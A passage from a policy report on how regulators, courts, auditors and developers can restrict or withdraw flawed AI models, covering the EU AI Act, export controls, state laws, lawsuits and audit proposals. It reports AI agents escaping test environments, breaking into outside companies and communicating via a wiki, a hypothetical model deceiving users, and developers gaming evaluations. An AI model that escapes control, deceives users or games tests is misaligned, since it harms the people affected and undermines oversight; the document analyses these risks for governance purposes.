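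| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | State attorney general, through a court | Much the same as in California |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending since November 16 | A judge | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, or a public nuisance |
| Nonprofits' suit against five developers | Pending since November 12 | A judge | A similar case, plus harm to the nonprofits themselves |
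| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Licensed auditors | Whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | The worker who suffered retaliation | That the employer punished a protected report |
| Anthropic's draft bill | In circulation, under revision | Federal government, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk |

### Europe's power to recall a model

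The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission three powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, and Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that they are meant to escalate. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give access, including to source code. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

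The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page requires less evidence for withdrawing or recalling a model than for measures to reduce its risk. Before the Commission asks for risk-reduction measures, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still have to defend a recall in the EU's courts, which expect measures to be proportionate, so it would probably want an evaluation first.

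A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Hiding a bad result could therefore be expensive for a developer even if the result would never have justified a recall.

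The procedure gives the developer several chances to respond. Before it asks for a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page explains that if the Commission wants to fine the developer, a regulation in force since August 10 lets the developer see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing. The developer can then go to court. A draft of that regulation provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*.

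The Commission has so far used only the mildest of its enforcement powers, which took effect on August 2. Late that month, the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies, mostly ones with which it had no informal contact. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In October, the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks on outside organisations because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

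The Act may not cover these attacks, because it exempts research and both companies' agents carried them out during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If the experts are right, the EU's power is clearest after a model's release, when withdrawing it is hardest, and weakest during development, when OpenAI found it easiest to stop a model.

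Staffing may be another reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

### Export controls as an emergency brake

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours, faster than any other route in the table could. The department didn't need a court's permission or have to publish its evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so a developer would have to make a harder argument, such as that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The department lifted the order before any court had ruled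 on whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export.

Export controls are also poorly suited to forcing the withdrawal of a flawed model. They restrict who may receive something, so they remove a model from the market only if the developer can't tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that checked every user's nationality could have obeyed the June order and kept serving Americans. That might be sensible if the danger is a foreign spy with a hacking tool, but it would make no sense for a model that gives bad medical advice, which harms Americans as much as foreigners.

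### Duties to report incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act does not let anyone order a model's withdrawal.

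New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to file a report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

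Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has filed at least one such report, about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report, though OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

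A reporting duty can't produce information that the developer doesn't have. The deadline usually starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report than one with good monitoring. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic discovered it, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. A 72-hour or 15-day deadline starting at discovery would not have made Anthropic report sooner.

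### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by having outsiders examine developers' safety practices. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements, which increase with the developer's size: risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, describe licensed Independent Verification Organizations that would judge whether a company's safety measures keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds.

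They argue that the public cannot tell a careful developer from a mediocre one, because the companies decide which failures to disclose. This is true of Anthropic's intrusions but less so of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim also noticed and could have disclosed itself. Licensing should keep out unqualified auditors, but New York City's hiring law suggests that it matters at least as much who picks the auditor and whether the auditor or the client publishes the report.

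The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so it could displace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Whether overriding state laws strengthens or weakens the law depends on what Congress puts in their place. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

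Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

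Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. In June it had to withdraw two models because of a letter that gave no details, and a court would at least have asked for them. A judge can also act within days when the danger is urgent. But the word "imminent" is a problem, because it might cover a model that helps a terrorist next month but would not cover one that slowly misleads millions of people, however strong the evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and on this point they have a good case.

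### Taking developers to court

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under two existing state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state is seeking orders to stop the alleged practices. However, the complaint is mostly about testing, and the state acknowledges in it that OpenAI puts safeguards on its released models, so OpenAI might be able to keep all its public products on sale even if the state wins on every claim.

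The state also wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, but it told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each customer whom OpenAI misled, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant.

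OpenAI knew about the 80 incidents because it had looked for them, and the number is now among the most quoted details of a lawsuit against it. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to keep such a list. The complaint partly addresses this worry by also accusing OpenAI of stonewalling, alleging that it responded to subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a court punished the concealment more heavily than the incidents, developers would have a reason to keep such lists and hand them over. So far these are only the state's allegations.

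Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the same competition law. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes the complaint as relying heavily on warnings from the companies' own executives, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". No court had ruled by mid-November.

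Unlike California, the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and a fear of future catastrophe is hard to present as that kind of loss. Their use of the executives' statements as evidence may also give companies a reason to stop warning about risks, even if the suit fails.

Florida's case shows how slowly and indirectly this route can work. The state sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. Bot Mutiny, which relays this, doesn't establish that the filing caused the pause, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution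 that month. Developers can also be sued for slowing down, as in a separate lawsuit that accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to do so.

### Who is protected for reporting

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer in another department who finds the same flaw has to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law but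 is less useful when the danger breaks no law.

The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, but New York's labour law already protects employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's general whistleblower directive, which protects people who report violations they learn of through their work, including contractors and suppliers.

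The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend federal protection to current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. It would cover reports of security vulnerabilities and of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger breaks no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and win reinstatement and double back pay. Workers could not waive these rights in an employment contract.

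All of these laws tie protection to a job. SB 53 did not protect Amazon's researchers when they found the Fable 5 jailbreak, because they were reporting on a developer that did not employ them. Nor does it protect a university scientist who tests a model through an ordinary account, and EU law usually doesn't either. The developer can close the scientist's account, cite its terms of use, or exclude the scientist from the next round of early access, and employment law offers little protection against any of this.

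### One finding, every route

Such a scientist might test a model with 500 million users and find that it seems to deceive the user about what it has checked in about 1 of every 1,000 conversations about personal finances. If every user had one such conversation a month, the model would give 500,000 deceptive answers a month. But the sample is small, and another AI model decided which answers were deceptive, so a fair reader might put the chance that the finding is true at 40%. In the earlier calculation, the threshold for withdrawing the model was 10% for society and 50% for the developer, so society should withdraw it, but the developer would rather keep it.

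| Route | Where the finding would stall |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At the AI Office, which may investigate but doesn't have to |
| Export controls | At the start, because there is no foreign threat and no way to submit evidence |
| SB 53 | At the definition of a critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act | At a similar definition, once the law takes effect |
| Suit by a state attorney general | At the subpoena, or in months of litigation |
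| Suit by the researcher or a nonprofit | At the need to show a loss of money or property |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | At its focus on catastrophic risk, unless an auditor took up the finding |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | At the start, because the researcher doesn't work for the developer |
| Anthropic's draft, if passed | In court, because the harm is neither imminent nor catastrophic |

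SB 53 covers deception only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It therefore doesn't cover a model that lies to customers about their pensions. The Office of Emergency Services would receive the scientist's report but have no power to do anything about the model.

EU law is more promising. The EU's code of practice for these models treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks, and a model that deceives people on this scale might raise concerns about either. The scientist could also approach the Act's scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to demand information. The Commission may then order an independent evaluation, which a 40% finding needs, but nobody outside the Commission can force it to. The Commission took until October to question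 OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins they had admitted in the summer, and a disputed result from one laboratory would have to wait behind those cases.

Ordinary consumer protection law may be the closest legal fit. If the developer advertises its model as honest and knows that it sometimes isn't, an attorney general has to prove only that the advertising misleads people, not that the model caused a catastrophe. A subpoena could reveal whether the developer's own tests also found dishonesty, but if the developer had never run such a test, the attorney general would have much less evidence.

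### How high the bar should be

Developers and their critics tend to argue about the evidence needed for a withdrawal as if the only question were how high to set the standard. A high standard stops the government from shutting down a model on a rumour, as it arguably did in June. But developers control most of the evidence, so a high standard also rewards a developer that never gathers any. If the standard is low, a developer risks losing the whole product each time it runs a test.

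We can compare some settings using the earlier calculation, in which 1 model in 100 was flawed. The figures below are expected losses per model, excluding the cost of testing and any harm during the wait.

| Rule | Developer's loss | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Withdraw after one positive test | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Withdraw after two independent positives | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Withdraw after two positives that share half their false alarms | 3.8 | 5.3 |

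As before, the low bar gives the developer a reason to refuse the test. A rule that demanded near-certainty would leave society close to the outcome in the first row, unless the developer acted voluntarily. Requiring two independent positives is better than either rule for both society and the developer. It leaves the developer better off with the tests than without them, because nearly all the false alarms are ruled out before they cause any losses.

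In the last row the two tests share too many mistakes, and the developer again prefers not to know. So the independence of the second test matters as much as the amount of evidence the law requires. This favours Article 92, which lets the Commission send in its own experts before it decides anything. The June order had no such step, and under Anthropic's draft the government would have to bring a judge evidence that it might have no means of obtaining. A bill could require a court's approval for withdrawal but set a much lower standard for ordering the second test, since an unnecessary test does much less harm than an unnecessary withdrawal.

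In practice, the two tests might measure slightly different things, and a dangerous flaw can do a lot of damage while the second evaluator is still setting up. In the worst cases, a restriction with a fixed end date is probably justified even on weak evidence.

### A government with too many roles

Whoever sets the standard, a government will usually apply it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, describe several other interests the US government has in the result. Federal agencies have agreements to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four developers, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, controls export licences for AI chips and is also responsible for promoting American business. Other agencies can bring antitrust cases.

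An agency that depends on a model, or wants American developers to stay ahead of China's, has a reason to play down a flaw, while an administration in a quarrel with a developer has a reason to exaggerate one. Some people suspect that such exaggeration happened in June. Neither the developer nor the public can easily tell which motive an evaluator has, because the government's evaluations are classified, according to Dillingham and colleagues.

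Dillingham and colleagues worry most that the executive branch might not want to find out that someone had secretly trained a model to favour a particular official or party. Federal testers have much less reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors than for loyalty to a company or a foreign state. A developer might train a model this way without being ordered to, if it thought that doing so would win it the next contract. There is no evidence that anyone has done this with a widely used model. The argument also applies to more ordinary flaws, since no part of a government wants to discover that the software it relies on is unsound.

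The Commission has its own conflicts of interest. It enforces the AI Act, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which now start in 2027 and 2028. It left Articles 91 to 93 on schedule.

The usual reply is that only a government can do the job, because nobody else can compel a developer to grant access. METR and Redwood got six days at OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to it. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment that illustrates the need for access. Researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Most outside evaluators can also only question the model.

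This is a strong argument for legal compulsion but a much weaker one for leaving that power with the agencies that buy and promote AI. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch, with a legal right to test the models that government uses and a duty to report to Congress. The team could not withdraw a model, so the Commerce Department or a court would still have to act on its findings. But officials would find it harder to ignore or invent a flaw if someone who didn't work for them had tested the same model. Congress also has some interest in promoting AI, since Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act will keep the United States the global leader in the field.

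Having the legal power to demand information also doesn't guarantee that regulators get what they need. California has subpoena power but says it received mostly public documents from OpenAI. The EU can fine a developer for refusing access, but it needs people who know what to ask for, and the companies it regulates are trying to hire the same people. The FAA had full legal access to Boeing's files but still didn't learn about the failed simulator test.

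## Proposals for protecting evaluators and making withdrawal easier

A scientist who tests a widely used model without the developer's permission can lose access to it, and a regulator may lack the staff to check the scientist's finding. Some proposals would protect people who look for flaws and make the flaws harder to hide. Others would make it easier to withdraw a model, so that developers and regulators have less reason to resist doing so. Developers could adopt most of these measures without a new law.

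### Audits with stated levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. They would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. Because audits differ so much in what they can rule out, the plan sorts them into four levels.

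| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and a way to switch off filters | Gaps between the developer's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Also internal records, staff interviews and some of the model's internals | Undisclosed models and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
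| 3, high | Several years | Also the weights, the training data and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues want level 1 to be the minimum for all leading developers and level 2 to be the near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at level 1. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had some features of level 2 but lasted only six days. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

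The plan covers whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. A developer might control its main product well while running a riskier internal model with fewer safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

To keep auditors independent, the plan would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer and require a waiting period before people move between audit firms and developers. An audit firm also could not depend on one client for much of its income. Other professions often cap that share at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues suggest those caps may be too low for a market with so few clients.

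Developers might still try to choose tests they expect to pass. Under the plan, auditors would pick their own measures and could widen the audit if they found something worrying. They would also count it against a developer if it refused access without good reason. Under this rule, METR and Redwood could have treated OpenAI's limits on their questions as evidence against the company, unless OpenAI justified them.

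These rules don't help if a developer refuses the audit. Miles Brundage founded an institute called AVERI to promote audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* suggests that pressure from business customers and insurers could make developers accept audits. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

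The EU has gone a little further. Its code of practice for general-purpose models kept a requirement for independent external evaluation despite talk of removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026. The requirement also applies only if the developer can find a qualified evaluator, so developers can cite a shortage of evaluators as a reason to skip it.

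### Too few auditors, and too many secrets

Qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to test the safety of the most advanced models. They suggest training academics, including graduate students, and combining AI specialists with security, law and accounting firms under one lead auditor. They think the existing talent could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels but not at the highest. If governments required more audits than qualified people could carry out, some audits would be careless and might falsely reassure the public.

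Deep access also creates a security risk, because everyone who can reach a model's weights is a possible target for thieves. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises with monitored computers, or by dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. But such limits can make it harder to recheck evidence. METR and Redwood, for example, could not recheck the Hugging Face records after they left OpenAI's building.

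Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip where an auditor's test can run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Who should pay the auditor

In the Gujarat experiment, a package of changes that included central payment made auditors more honest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers, or the whole industry through a levy could also pay. They recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work and it is unclear which would suit AI. They still want progress by the end of 2026 towards an alternative to payment by the audited company, which they would not allow at level 3.

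Auditing ten developers a year at level 2 would cost somewhat over $10 million, which the industry could easily cover with a levy. Deciding who controls the fund would be harder. If developers ran it, they could favour lenient auditors collectively instead of individually. A regulator would be more independent of developers, but its government might use or promote the models.

Brundage and colleagues are optimistic about insurers because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a stake in the idea. The argument is sound for insurers that pay for the harm a model causes, because they would want to hear about flaws early. But policies have limits. An insurer whose cover stops at $100 million loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million one, so it has little reason to pay auditors to look for the worst flaws.

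An insurer that covers a developer's lost revenue during a withdrawal has the opposite incentive, because it pays when the model goes offline and so would prefer an auditor who finds nothing. Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, as some have begun to do. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Insurers might therefore pay for audits of a model's medical advice, for example, while a levy pays for audits of catastrophic risks.

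### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

Most outsiders who look for flaws use ordinary accounts and are not auditors or under contract with the developer. The terms of use often forbid the tests they want to run. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had documented what he called its "visual plagiarism problem".

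The researchers also described people who tested for milder problems because they feared the company's reaction, or who shared serious findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research, so it cannot show how many others never started.

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to close their accounts, and to offer an appeal if it does so by mistake. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance. They also want someone other than the developer to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time.

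These promises would remove much of the fear of punishment while placing little burden on an honest developer. An attacker who posed as a researcher would lose protection by breaking the rules, but the developer might discover this too late, which is a good reason to use advance approval for the most dangerous tests. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

Researchers would have duties too, including reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details confidential for a fixed period, usually 90 days. That period suits a jailbreak that the developer can block within weeks. If a model is misleading millions of people and the developer has no fix, 90 days of confidentiality mostly protects the developer. Letting researchers inform a regulator immediately would address this problem without giving attackers instructions.

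Developers have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the paper. In January 2026, the reporting platform HackerOne published standard terms for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt them agree not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else sues, according to CyberScoop. The terms cover attempts to bypass safeguards, but each company decides whether to adopt them, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide.

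Professional auditors may also need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. A small audit firm might then turn down the riskiest models, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues want to protect only auditors who follow established good practice, because broader protection might leave a victim of the model with nobody to sue.

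A safe harbour gets a finding to one developer, but other developers' models may have the same flaw. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers warn each other, perhaps through bodies like the centres where companies share information about cyberattacks. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face served as such a warning to Anthropic, which then found break-ins by its own agents. Sharing reports would also make it less embarrassing to be the first company to admit a problem. Competitors could still learn who is ahead, though, and developers would need to comply with competition law.

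### Hiding the test from the developer

Evaluators need to keep some information, such as test questions, secret from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes how each side's need for information conflicts with the other's need for privacy. The evaluator needs to know how the model works, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer wants to check that the evaluator is following the rules, which may mean seeing the test questions.

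A developer that knows the test questions can train the model on them. Knowing only how the evaluator scores the test can also be enough to game it. For example, if the score is the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches, a filter that blocks every request earns a perfect score.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of AI developers cheating on outside tests to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs to recognise the official test, and weakened the car's pollution controls the rest of the time. An AI developer could cheat more easily because outside tests usually run on its own servers. Some developers offer not to keep the test data, but evaluators have no reliable way to check.

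Anthropic's staff have made a good argument for more openness from evaluators. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, they wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues would instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Their approach is sensible when the evaluator is checking the developer's claims, but sharing the method may be better when both sides are only looking for flaws to repair.

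Keeping test questions secret can also hide flaws in the test. A second evaluator could review the questions without showing them to the developer, which would also allow back-checks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary, cryptography or secure hardware for the longer term. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material. Evaluators could plant distinctive text in their questions and later check whether a new model had learned it, but if it had, the test would have lost its value by then.

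These measures make cheating harder, but a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can still refuse the test.

### Releasing a model in stages

Several other proposals aim to make withdrawal easier. The simplest is to release a model to a small group first and widen access gradually. The first users have not yet built their work around the model, so withdrawing it disrupts each of them less. Staged release also limits the harm a flaw can do before anyone notices it.

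A rare flaw can easily go unnoticed in a small release. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and 10,000 early users have ten conversations each. The flaw has only a 63% chance of appearing even once, and someone still has to recognise it. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, the flaw will appear about 5,000 times.

Staged release works only if the developer looks for the right problems and is willing to stop when it finds them. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who liked it. Staged release also delays revenue and gives the chosen users an advantage over their competitors. When the developer picks those users, it may pick friendly ones.

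GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features and Mythos 5 both went only to small groups. When Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5, far fewer customers lost access than with Fable 5.

### Fallback models and shared losses

Claude Opus 4.8 served as a fallback for most of Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A fallback has to run on spare computers and may not fit every product. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a fallback that can process less text at once, which would fail on requests that were too long.

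Under some proposals, contracts would require customers to plan for a sudden loss of access, especially where lives are at stake. A hospital might go back to ordinary software or to its staff, provided the staff still know how to do the work. Some customers will sign such a contract and never test their plan. Developers would also exempt emergency withdrawals from their guarantees of continuous service, so that they don't have to choose between breaking a contract and running a dangerous model.

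A fallback may have the same flaw as the model it replaces, especially if the developer trained both in similar ways. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer shuts down a deceptive model and keeps its predecessors offline until it has checked them too.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest reducing the developer's loss through mutual insurance, which shipping companies use to share large losses. AI developers could pay into a pool that reimburses part of the loss when one of them has to withdraw a model. The table applies these ideas to the earlier calculation, in which the flaw would cause a harm of 1,000 and the developer would bear a fifth of it.

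| Arrangement | Developer's cost of withdrawal | Society's cost | Developer withdraws above | Society should withdraw above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Fallback model | 20 | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| Fallback with an even chance of the same flaw | 20 | 20 | 20% | 4% |
| Pool pays 80% of the developer's loss | 20 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Fallback, and pool pays 80% | 4 | 20 | 2% | 2% |

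If the fallback might share the flaw, the developer's threshold for withdrawing the model rises from a 10% to a 20% chance that the flaw is real. A single positive test, which gives a 15% chance, is then no longer enough, so it is worth testing the fallback before anyone needs it.

The pool makes the developer's threshold for withdrawal match society's, because the developer then bears one fifth of both the cost of withdrawal and the harm. It doesn't reduce the disruption to customers. A more generous pool would encourage needless withdrawals and might make developers careless before release. Whoever ran the pool would also have a reason to dispute whether a withdrawal was necessary, so an independent evaluator should decide that. O'Brien and colleagues don't specify the pool's rules, but they note that the rules would have to prevent free riding.

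### Agreeing on the response in advance

O'Brien and colleagues' *Deployment Corrections* mainly covers emergency planning. In their framework, a developer lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe, sets a threshold for acting on each, and decides who has the authority to act. It then monitors the model. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer restricts or withdraws it, warns governments and customers, and switches on a fallback. Afterwards it repairs the model and investigates why its earlier checks failed.

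For example, the threshold might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then keep the model available only to customers whose work is critical to safety, and move everyone else to the previous version until it had fixed the problem.

Deciding this in advance makes it harder for managers to demand stronger evidence after an unwelcome result. The framework can also take the decision away from them. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once they mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The head of the night team then cuts off the rest. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can trigger a pause.

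The automatic limit would have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because people tend to be satisfied with a model that flatters them. O'Brien and colleagues admit they don't know how to handle harms that build up slowly, and they warn that developers may set their thresholds too high. An outside evaluator could review the thresholds before release, when they are easier to change.

Drug developers sometimes pause trials on weak evidence of harm. In 2020 AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused Covid-19 trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatments were responsible. In such cases an independent board investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. A trial is easier to pause than a product in daily use, but an AI developer could likewise suspend a model and let someone else decide when it is safe to bring back.

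*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same measures. However, it calls *Deployment Corrections* "our report", so it doesn't show that the idea had spread beyond the people who proposed it. Developers have since adopted similar measures, though not necessarily because of the framework. Examples include OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing top-priority alerts and the draft severity scale for jailbreaks. In both cases, the developer still judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

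### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most ambitious advance commitment is a promise to stop development and deployment. Anthropic made one in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause both if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise.

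Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave two reasons for the change, "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Axios, Anthropic argues in the new policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. In June Anthropic called for a global pause, which is consistent with its objection to pausing alone.

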